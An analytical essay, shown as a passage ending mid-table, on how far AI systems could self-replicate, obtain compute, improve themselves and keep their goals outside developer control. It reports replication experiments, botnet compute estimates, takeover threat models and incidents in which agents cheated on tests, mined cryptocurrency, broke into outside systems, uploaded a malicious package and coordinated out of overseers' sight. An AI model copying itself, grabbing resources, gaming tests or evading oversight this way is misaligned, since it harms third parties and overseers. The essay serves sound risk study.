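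A smaller model is much faster on such a device, but less useful. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) tried a Google model with 1 billion weights on a small home computer that also had 4 gigabytes of memory. It wrote about 13 tokens a second. Saxton gave it a list of three devices it could control and told it to refuse requests about anything else. When he asked for the garage light, which was not on the list, the model issued a command to turn it on. The version with 4 billion weights might have done better, but it needed more memory than the computer had free. This was one evening's test with six prompts, but it illustrates the difficulty. A household device can run a weak model quickly, or it can be combined with many others to run a better one very slowly.

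Zhou and Freeman's second test was whether an agent could install a model on unfamiliar hardware. The agent, which had 9 billion weights, succeeded on eight of nine types of machine. According to a Chinese news report, 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), the agent was Qwen3.5-9B and the model it installed was Llama 3.1 8B, so it was again installing a different model from its own, although one of similar size.

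The same agent improved when a fresh instance could take over from a stuck attempt, using its notes on errors and strategies. The first generation succeeded 45 per cent of the time and the five later ones between 61 and 84 per cent, with no change to the weights. 量子位 adds that letting the small model consult a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, did not help, because the small model could not formulate useful questions. A population of agents could pass on lessons about particular devices in a few kilobytes of text.

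The third test covered the whole replication cycle. The researchers set up eight cloud machines that behaved like Android devices, on a network cut off from the internet, and planted a worm on one. It had to find the other machines, copy itself over, get a model running on each and start the next generation. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model tested that completed the cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

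Two features of this test limit what it shows about household devices. The machines accepted connections without a login, which is why Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound. GLM-5.2 also ran on a separate server, because the imitation devices were too small to run it, as The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) explains. Switching off that server would presumably have ended the outbreak. This second limitation seems to me more serious for anyone who reads the headline claim as a description of the test.

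No single system has combined the abilities shown in the three tests. The TV boxes ran a model that a person had installed, the small agent could install a model but not complete the cycle, and the agent that completed the cycle needed a server. Zhou and Freeman write that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They roughly estimate that models of 30 billion weights or fewer will match GLM-5.2's performance on the same simplified test by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their past rate. A small model that did so could still fail against devices that require a password, or work too slowly on cheap hardware to spread.

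Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, rejected the post's conclusion. As Nolan reports, he objected that the researchers' software launched the agents, that their instructions were to spread, and that the machines required no login. The first two points count against any claim that an AI would spread on its own initiative, but they matter less if the worm is started by a criminal, who would launch it and tell it to spread. The missing login matters in both cases. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the tests left out some security steps.

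### What two million devices could run

Zhou and Freeman's result invites a larger calculation. Criminals already control big networks of hijacked devices, and 量子位 cites one, Kimwolf, that had more than 2 million at its peak, many of them cheap TV boxes. In groups of 15, they would make about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-weight model. At 0.39 tokens a second each, the total is

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{15} \times 0.39 \approx 52{,}000 \text{ tokens per second}$$

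量子位 gives a total of 80,000 tokens a second and equates that with 40 H100 processors. To reach 80,000, each group would have to produce 0.6 tokens a second, 50% faster than the measured speed. At the same conversion rate, 52,000 tokens a second is equivalent to about 26 H100s.

An agent could rent 26 H100s for about $1,700 a day at October's transaction price of $2.74 an hour. Two million stolen devices would therefore supply roughly as much computing as a modest business could pay for. Even this estimate is probably too high, because the 15 boxes in the test shared a local network. Boxes in separate homes would exchange partial results over household internet connections, which would add delay at every step.

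Such a network has no central server to switch off, but each copy runs slowly. If an agent had to write 100,000 tokens of plans and commands to set up a new copy, this would take three days at 0.39 tokens a second, not counting the time spent reading error messages. That fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation that the population would take days to double. The population would also have little capacity left for paid work, although it would have no rent to pay.

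### How many targets a copy needs

A population spreads if each copy makes, on average, more than one working copy before it stops. Let *n* be the number of machines a copy examines in its lifetime, *a* the share that it could enter and that have suitable hardware, and *p* its chance of success on a machine of that kind. The condition for spread is

$$n \times a \times p > 1$$

The laboratory experiments mostly measured *p*, because the researchers chose the targets and so set *a* at or near 1. The next table uses Palisade's success rates without refusals. Its last column assumes, only for illustration, that one machine in a thousand is suitable.

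| Agent | Chance of success | Suitable targets needed | Machines to examine if 1 in 1,000 is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | More than 1.2 | 1,240 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | More than 3 | 3,000 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 19% | More than 5.2 | 5,200 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | More than 18 | 18,000 |

The first row understates how many targets a spreading population would need. Opus 4.6 installs a Qwen model, so from the second generation on, each copy requires more than five targets, the figure for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Opus 4.6 could direct every generation only by running on Anthropic's servers, where the company could cut it off.

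Time is a smaller obstacle than the supply of targets. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes per replication, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a median of ten days before companies detect an intrusion. In that time, an undetected copy could make more than 200 attempts at an hour each. Owners of expensive processors would probably notice sooner, because a copy has to use them heavily, but even one day allows 24 attempts. That is plenty for a model with a one-in-three chance of success on each attempt, if it can find suitable machines.

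An outbreak can die out by chance even when each copy makes more than one new copy on average. If every copy of a model with a one-in-three success rate tries exactly four suitable targets, it makes 1.33 new copies on average, yet about 43 per cent of outbreaks that begin with a single copy would die out.

Small gains in *p* help most when success is rare. Raising *p* from 6 to 12 per cent means a copy needs about eight fewer suitable targets, while raising it from 81 to 100 per cent reduces the number needed by only a quarter of a target. Once a model succeeds most of the time, getting better at installation matters little, and replication depends almost entirely on *n* and *a*.

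### Finding real targets

None of the four experiments measured *a*, the share of real machines that a copy could use. Palisade's researchers expect it to be the main bottleneck. Few servers on the internet have processors big enough to run a capable model, and a copy needs one that is also reachable and badly protected. Palisade's targets had no defensive software, and the login details an agent needed were in places where real websites rarely keep them. An agent attacking a real company would usually have to get through more layers of security after the first break-in.

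A model's size may also make its copying easier to detect. A cybersecurity expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* argues that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources to replicate feasibly. Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic. Palisade's researchers reply that large transfers are routine where people work on AI, and that it is hard to define a fixed warning sign because their agents moved the files in several ways.

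Each side is describing a different kind of network. A transfer of 119 gigabytes would stand out in an accountant's office but might pass for ordinary work at a company that trains models. Companies of the second kind also have most of the processors that could run a copy. However, they have strong reasons to monitor processor use, and an unexplained running model is easier to recognise than a large file.

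Household devices are numerous, their owners rarely update them, and nobody monitors what they run. 量子位 suggests that internet providers could look for TV boxes that suddenly move gigabytes of data. That might work for boxes that send the model on to others, since a TV box has little reason to upload so much. It would work less well if each new copy downloaded the weights from a public site, because a small model is only a few gigabytes, about the size of a film, and TV boxes download films all the time.

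Stronger default security would directly affect *a*. Britain, for example, has banned weak default passwords on connected devices. If such a rule halved the share of devices a copy could enter, each copy would have to examine twice as many devices to keep the population from shrinking. A copy that runs at 0.39 tokens a second may not have time for that, while one on a stolen data-centre processor probably would.

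## Improving itself outside a laboratory

An AI system does not get better at its work by copying itself, so the pipeline also depends on self-improvement. Nearly all the evidence on AI improving AI comes from AI companies, and a rogue population would have only a tiny fraction of their compute.

### Four kinds of improvement

A system can improve itself by writing better notes and instructions, building better tools and scaffolds, training its existing weights further, or training a successor. The table gives a rough cost for each, based on October's price of $2.74 an hour for an H100 and the earlier figure of $132 a day to run a small copy. The durations are assumptions. The last row uses Barnett's estimate of how many processors are needed to train a frontier model.

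| Kind | What changes | Assumed effort | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and instructions | Text files | Minutes of one copy's time | Under $1 |
| Tools and scaffold | The software around the model | One day to two weeks of one copy's time | $130 to $1,800 |
| Further training | The existing weights | One day to one month on eight processors | $530 to $16,000 |
| A successor | A new set of weights | Three months on 10,000 to 100,000 processors | $59 million to $590 million |

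Writing notes takes almost no resources and can help a good deal. Zhou and Freeman's small agents, for example, installed models more reliably after reading their predecessors' notes. But notes mostly help a model use abilities it already has.

Better software can keep a copy running that would otherwise run out of money. The copy in the earlier example that loses $12 a day at October's prices could rewrite its software to do the same work with 20 per cent less processor time. Its costs would fall from $132 a day to about $105, leaving a surplus of about $15. One copy could do the programming and share the result with all the others. However, the programs commonly used to run models are already efficient, so the easy savings may be gone.

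Further training usually takes several times as much memory as running the model, because the machine also has to store the corrections to each weight. With shortcuts that adjust only a small fraction of the weights, one rented server can train a small model. The training run may then cost the agent less than working out what to train on or testing several versions.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives an idea of what such research costs. It describes how the company gave agents running on Claude an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using roughly $18,000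 of compute. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment.

One copy would struggle to afford $18,000, but a large population could pay it easily. In the earlier example, before rents rose, each copy had a surplus of $24 a day and a new copy cost $240. One copy would need 750 days to save for the project, while 1,000 copies could pay for it with less than a day's surplus, though they would have to give up 75 new copies. If the research raised each copy's income by just 2 per cent, from $120 to $122.40 a day, the population's growth would rise from 10 to 11 per cent a day. In about eight days, the population would reach the size it would have had without the project. The research might also find nothing, but a bigger population can afford more attempts.

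Training a successor costs far more. Even the low estimate of $59 million covers only one run, not the many smaller experiments a laboratory does first to work out what to run.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Models have become very good at improving code when somebody else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

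The 52-fold speedup was measured in a test, not in real training runs. Anthropic notes that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that the comparison between models is more informative. The test is most relevant to the second kind of self-improvement, in which an agent makes its own software cheaper to run.

As of May 2026, Claude was also writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

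METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at the overall pace of progress instead. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a combined index of benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

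METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. But METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

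The estimate surprised even people who follow the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). In response to the estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI.

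By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating parts of it. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), AI writes over 75 per cent of Google DeepMind's production code, but around 88 per cent of code changes still need repeated guidance or contributions from people. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

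Both of Google's statements could be true. AI might do much of the work while each advance becomes harder to find, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant later work. AI writes most of the code at both Google and Anthropic, yet their overall pace seems to have changed by different amounts. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI is improving itself.

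### Doing research without a laboratory

A rogue system would have to decide for itself what to try next. Anthropic examined 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Mythos Preview's suggestion was judged better than the person's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. At another 127 moments, when the person's choice had been a strong one, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. Good human researchers therefore still seem to add a lot, although the exact figures are somewhat uncertain because another Claude model did the judging.

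The system would also have to know whether it had improved. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizons. A time horizon is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. On largely software tasks, the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse at designing new tests of AI ability. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though newer models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

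A system that designs bad tests could retrain itself and get worse without detecting the decline. It could also cheat on its tests. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. Laboratory staff can investigate a suspiciously high score, but an unsupervised copy that cheated on its own test might send the useless update to all the other copies.

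Even so, success at many of the skills the pipeline requires is easy to check, for example by seeing whether a new copy answers or a payment arrives. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration in programming and mathematics, where computers can verify answers and developers can reward models for correct ones. A rogue population could train on its own successes and failures in the same way. This would work well for installation, where the result is known within an hour. It would work less well for running a business, where a poor decision may not lose money for weeks and the cause of the loss may be hard to identify.

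Experiments are a harder problem, because AI assistance speeds up the programming but does not shorten the time processors need to run them. Suppose a laboratory spends five days programming and analysing each experiment and five days running it. If AI makes the programming and analysis ten times faster, the cycle falls from 10 days to 5.5, making it about 1.8 times faster. A rogue population with a hundredth of the compute would need 500 days to run the same experiment. The same AI would shorten the population's cycle from 505 days to 500.5, or by less than 1 per cent.

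A population of AIs could run smaller experiments, but their results may not hold for larger models. For instance, the method that the Claude agents found for supervising a stronger model did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This would be less of a problem for a population trying to improve a small model, because it could test ideas on the model it uses.

### The compute gap

The next table compares three rogue clusters with 100,000 processors, the upper end of Barnett's range. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The last column assumes the laboratory's training run takes three months.

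| Rogue compute | H100s | Shortfall | Orders of magnitude | Time to repeat the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rented server | 8 | 12,500 times | 4.1 | 3,100 years |
| $29 million a year of rent, 1 per cent of the email fraud losses | 1,200 | 83 times | 1.9 | 21 years |
| A thousand small copies | 2,000 | 50 times | 1.7 | 12.5 years |

The 2 million hijacked household devices in the earlier estimate match only about 26 H100s, roughly 4,000 times too few for a training run on 100,000 processors. If the run used 10,000 processors instead, every shortfall would be ten times smaller, and the thousand copies could repeat the run in 15 months.

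These comparisons make the rogue population look more capable than it would be. They count a laboratory's processors as H100s, although the newest ones are faster. They also assume that the rogue processors are in one place. Training a large model requires processors to exchange data constantly over very fast connections, so a thousand copies scattered among hundreds of hosting companies could not do it efficiently. The copies would also not be earning money for rent while they were training.

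The gap in spending is similar. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, according to The News International. This is about 7,000 times the $29 million a year in the table, or 3.8 orders of magnitude, although much of it will serve Google's customers. Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies run their own models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. This offhand figure is for using models rather than training them, but it is close to the gap for a single rented server.

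A population with a lot of money could, in theory, close much of the gap. The full $2.9 billion lost to email fraud would rent about 120,000 H100s for a year. But renting that many without attracting attention would be extremely difficult, especially when suppliers have sold out.

No one knows how much compute dangerous self-improvement would require. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* proposes a threshold that agents would cross if they could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly (for example, within a year), with help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills, and with "less than 100x" the compute that leading developers use for training. The last condition presumably means less than a hundredth of that compute. If a leading developer trains on 100,000 processors, a hundredth is 1,000, enough to run 500 of the small copies.

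The paper describes two ways this might happen. Agents could improve their algorithms, which would make them better at improving algorithms, or they could train on data they generate, which would make them better at generating useful data. It calls both speculative and says AI may never cross the threshold. METR's estimate that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is weak evidence that it will, because that speed-up depended on the company's compute and staff.

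### Falling behind, or keeping up with releases

If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year. Laboratories would then have models that could handle tasks of around 270 hours, while a rogue population that kept its original model would still have a 27-hour horizon. The population could hardly match that pace through its own research with a fiftieth of a large training cluster and no human researchers, so the people who expect rogue systems to fall behind seem right on this point.

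But the population can avoid most of that research by switching to each new open-weight model. Suppose that open-weight models are *L* months behind the best ones. The laboratories' time horizon is then longer than the population's by a factor of

$$2^{L/3.6}$$

If the lag is six months, the factor is about 3.2. The population stays behind, but its relative disadvantage doesn't grow unless the lag does.

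A bank can buy access to a new commercial model on the day of its release, but it then has to approve the model, connect it to its payment systems and retrain its staff. If that takes a year, and the copies immediately adopt open-weight models that are six months behind the frontier, the copies' models will be six months newer than the bank's. A defender that is slow to adopt new models can therefore have a weaker one than the copies do.

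Switching might not work. The new model might be too large for the processors that the population uses, which would make each copy cost more to run. It might also refuse to take part until someone trained the refusals away. If developers stopped publishing their best weights, the population would soon be using old models unless it stole newer ones.

An agent could also improve inside a laboratory before leaving. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* warns that agents might use processors intended for experiments to do unauthorised research, including on how to copy themselves to new machines. Taking 0.1 per cent of 100,000 processors would give them 100, which would otherwise cost about $6,600 a day to rent. That is far too few processors to train a frontier successor, but enough to refine tools and retrain smaller models. Agents would also have access to the laboratory's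 private code and methods, which could be more valuable than the processors.

More simply, an agent could wait while the company trained a better model as usual, and the new model could then escape. This would need no secret research, although the company would probably notice a model escaping sooner than a hosting company would notice one more customer. The escaped model would start at or near the frontier, but without further access to the laboratory it would fall behind as quickly as any other fixed model. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* compares escaped models that improve themselves to ticking time bombs, because they might become extremely dangerous only after months or years. To become that dangerous, they would have to keep improving with the compute they could obtain outside the laboratory.

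In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. We can't infer much from this about whether an escaped model could keep up with the laboratories, because better research models make the laboratories faster too.

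### Keeping its goals through retraining

A model that trains itself further might end up with different goals. Nobody can look up a model's goals in its weights, because the goals are at best a pattern spread across billions of numbers. Training changes those numbers in whatever way improves the score. If a copy trained itself on records of successful sales, it might become better at selling but also more willing to deceive other copies. Training a successor from scratch is riskier, because none of the old weights carry over.

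Anthropic suggests that the occasional misalignment in today's models, meaning behaviour that the developer did not intend, could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. A rogue model trying to pass its goals on to its successor would face the same problem, with fewer tools for detecting it.

A rogue model might pass its goals to a successor by choosing the successor's training data. *Bare Minimum Mitigations* warns that agents inside a laboratory could do this as a form of sabotage, by generating large amounts of data with particular goals embedded in it. The rogue model would still have to check the result, and a more capable successor might give the expected answers without sharing the goals. Anthropic gave its agents a similar problem, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. Their success in a small test suggests that a model might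 eventually learn to do this, but there is no good evidence that any model can reliably preserve its goals this way today.

The difficulty could deter a model that cares strongly about the future and understands the risk. Such a model could limit itself to improving its notes and tools, which leaves its weights unchanged. But rewriting its instructions can also change its behaviour, so even these improvements are not completely safe. The model would also have to reject every new open-weight model, since switching would mean giving up any goals that exist only in its current weights.

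I doubt this would hold back most plausible rogue populations. If a criminal tells an agent to make money, the goal is stored in a text file that the agent can give to the next model. A model with no strong goals would have little reason to object to retraining. A reluctant model may also misjudge how much an update would change it, and agree to small updates that add up to a large change.

Competition would weaken the deterrent further. If 1 per cent of copies were willing to retrain, and retraining let their number grow by 15 per cent a day while the rest grew by 10 per cent, they would be as numerous as the rest after about 103 days. Such selection requires differences between copies, which are more likely in a population that draws on several models.

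## Whether models would try, and what has happened

The experiments on earning and copying don't show how the pipeline would start outside a laboratory. A person could launch it, an agent could start it to finish an assigned task, or a model could start it for its own aims.

### Three ways to start

Something close to a deliberate launch happened in October 2026. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, reported that a malicious agent was looking for exposed language models to hijack and recruiting other agents to mine cryptocurrency. Antipov (2026), in *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий*, apparently writing about the same operation, describes an agent that received a single order and took 100,000 actions to infect servers and install mining programs. An agent that takes over models already running on other people's machines doesn't have to move weights.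 A population can grow this way under Crawley and Tanaka's definition, although the owner of each hijacked model can still switch it off.

An agent could also start acquiring resources and copying itself to finish an ordinary job. Suppose a company asks an agent to run a large set of calculations, and the budget runs out halfway. The agent might find a way into another cloud account and start more copies of itself to finish on time. It would have no interest in surviving and would have a reason to stop once the calculations were done. With an open-ended task such as "increase this shop's profits", however, it could keep gathering resources indefinitely.

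A model with aims of its own would be the hardest to deal with, because completing a task would not fulfill those aims and it would have a lasting reason to hide from the people who could change or delete it.

### Why many goals favour gaining resources

Safety researchers have long warned that powerful AI systems will have "convergent instrumental goals" whatever their overall mission, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026). These are intermediate goals that help with almost any final goal. Money buys what a system needs, extra compute lets it do more at once, and it can't finish its task if someone switches it off. A model could therefore seek money, compute and survival without valuing any of them for its own sake.

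The strength of this reasoning depends on the task. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be an agent's chance of success with the resources it has, *p*<sub>1</sub> its chance with extra resources that it would have to take without permission, and *q* the chance that somebody stops it for taking them. An agent that cares only about finishing the task gains from taking them if

$$(1 - q)\,p_1 > p_0$$

Suppose the agent has a 90 per cent chance of success without stealing a server and a 95 per cent chance with a stolen one, but attempting the theft carries a 10 per cent risk that the agent is stopped. Stealing the server lowers its overall chance to 85.5 per cent, so it does better not to steal. If the task is impossible by permitted means, *p*<sub>0</sub> is zero, and even a small chance of success makes the theft worthwhile.

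A trained model does not necessarily reason this way. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, which could be using the tools provided or stopping to ask when they fail. A model with such habits might never consider stealing a server. The computer scientist Cal Newport sees unpredictability rather than a rogue intelligence in the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. He says language models often produce quirky plans for the goals people give them.

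But training can also produce the opposite habit. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. The training reinforced this behaviour, and the run contributed to the model behind most of the break-in. General arguments can't establish which habits a particular model has, so researchers have to observe how it behaves in tempting situations.

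### Copying to keep a service running

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models without telling any of them to replicate. In one scenario, the agent managed an online service on a cluster (a group of linked servers managed together) and had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as demand rose. It could give the cluster commands, including a routine one that increased the number of running copies of its own service. Each model had ten trials.

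This environment strongly invited copying, and most of the models copied themselves in nearly every trial. The headline result is that more than half of the models showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication, which here means making more copies than the task required. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Trials with at least one copy | Trials with more copies than needed | Total copies in ten trials |
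|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct | 10 | 10 | 66 |
| Qwen3-32b, reasoning off | 10 | 10 | 44 |
| Qwen3-32b, reasoning on | 10 | 8 | 38 |
| o4-mini | 9 | 6 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-70b-instruct | 7 | 0 | 11 |

Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in every trial, so they would have scored the same on a test that recorded only success, but the Qwen model made more than three times as many copies. GPT-4o's total comes largely from one bad run. Two copies were enough for Claude Sonnet 4 to complete the task, and if GPT-4o made no more than that in each of its other nine trials, it made at least 20 in the remaining one.

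Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning before acting reduces excess copying. The evidence from Qwen3-32b is weak, since the difference is only two trials in ten, but a smaller Qwen model showed the same pattern.

An agent that starts an extra copy of an overloaded service may only be leaving a safety margin, as a human engineer might. The agent in this scenario acted inside a cluster that its operator had given it and could shut down. Running a routine scaling command is also a much smaller step than installing a complete replica on another machine. The scenario mainly shows how carefully models use resources they already have.

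Two variations put the task in conflict with other instructions. When the instructions forbade the agent to use the cluster's resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself altogether, and o4-mini copied itself in two trials, down from nine. Qwen3-32b with reasoning off still copied itself in nine trials. Claude Sonnet 4 copied itself in all ten trials despite the ban, although it had never made a surplus copy before, so a model that avoids surplus copies can still disobey a ban. The other variation added a threat of shutdown, and none of the four models compared copied itself more often than in the standard version.

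### When the permitted tool fails

*PropensityBench* gives agents a more explicit choice between safe and harmful behaviour. Each agent has a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions state that both tools achieve the same result, warn the agent not to use the harmful one, and describe the consequences of using it. The safe tool then returns an error every time, while messages put the agent under growing pressure, such as a deadline, a shortage of resources, a threat to its survival or an offer of more power. The benchmark applies six kinds of pressure to 979 scenarios, making 5,874 tasks.

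Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest tendency to choose the harmful tool, at 79.0 per cent, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8 per cent when the harmful tools had alarming names and 59.3 per cent when the same tools had innocent names, with the same descriptions and warnings. A low score may therefore mean only that a model avoids alarming words. The scores combine self-proliferation with cybersecurity, biological and chemical scenarios, so they do not give a separate rate for attempts to replicate.

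Because the safe tool never works, *p*<sub>0</sub> is zero in every scenario. An agent can only use the harmful tool or fail, whereas an employee in the same position could ask a manager for help. The harmful choice in the benchmark also takes only one command. Copying a model to another machine takes many steps, and a model might reconsider at any of them. High scores show that a model can break a rule when no permitted option works, but they give little evidence of how often real work would put a model in that position.

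METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that METR gave little weight to tests like these in its Frontier Risk Report on four AI companies. METR relied more on actual incidents, the incentives that training creates, and the companies' attempts to provoke bad behaviour. It concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

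METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible in the months after the assessment. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Most evidence of motive therefore concerns agents that misbehave for the sake of an assigned task.

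### Breaking in and breaking out

In October 2026 the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut counted two kinds of incident as having happened, breaking in and breaking out. An agent breaks in when it enters somebody else's system, and breaks out when it gets past the limits of its own environment. He distinguished these from full escape and insider infiltration, which he did not count as having happened. A full escape would put the model itself beyond its developer's control, which is how premise 1 would come true for an unreleased model. Insider infiltration would involve an AI that already has a trusted place in an organisation.

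In an early case, a team linked with the Chinese company Alibaba was training an agent called ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers that looked like cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach the internal network. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but then matched the alerts to times when an agent was running code. The agent had diverted processors from training to mining and opened a remote-access connection to an outside machine, though neither was part of any task.

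This would be the clearest example of an agent taking compute to make money without being asked, but the details are uncertain. *Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning (training by reward), yet describes it in a section on collecting training data, which involved several different models. A follow-up post, apparently from Alibaba, gave a milder version, in which a model auditing a server for unusual processor use simulated a mining program so that it would have something suspicious to investigate, and never left its sandbox. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither reports that the agent earned or spent anything.

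The Anthropic cases are better documented. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of model activity and confirmed a fourth incident, from January 2026. In every case the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so it did not have to escape its test environment to reach real systems.

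Claude Mythos 5 went furthest towards obtaining resources. It needed a phone number to register an email address, so it tried to use other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service, opened an account with PyPI, the public library of Python software, and uploaded a malicious package, which was not a copy of the model. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

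The other three incidents involved break-ins but no reported attempt to raise money. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and deleted records there. An unreleased research model entered outside accounts, then stopped when it identified them as real. But it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from the same points, so it may have stopped by chance. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after finding no way to abandon its task.

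### The Hugging Face incident

The most extensive case began at OpenAI in May 2026. Agents in separate sandboxes were supposed to work alone and, in many cases, without the internet. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store, and then that the store could fetch internet pages for them. By early July their activity had put the store out of service. OpenAI rebuilt it on 8 July, which wiped the messages, but the agents had a new message board and internet access the same day.

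METR and Redwood Research then investigated what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. They ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. Later they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and on 19 July a security alert led staff to investigate.

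ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. This fits the earlier inequality, because an agent gets nothing for giving up on an impossible task but might still succeed by breaking the rules.

The agents obtained accounts and compute, divided up work and recovered from a partial clean-up, which is more of the pipeline than in any other incident covered. But they did not fund themselves. OpenAI had started them and was paying to run them, and neither OpenAI nor Greenblatt describes an agent installing its own weights elsewhere. The agents also did not need to survive a shutdown, because nobody had ordered one yet. Once staff understood what was happening, they began stopping the runs and quarantined the main model's weights, which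 is roughly what one would expect from METR's conclusion in the spring.

| Event | Obtaining resources | Copying itself | Staying in operation | Improving itself |
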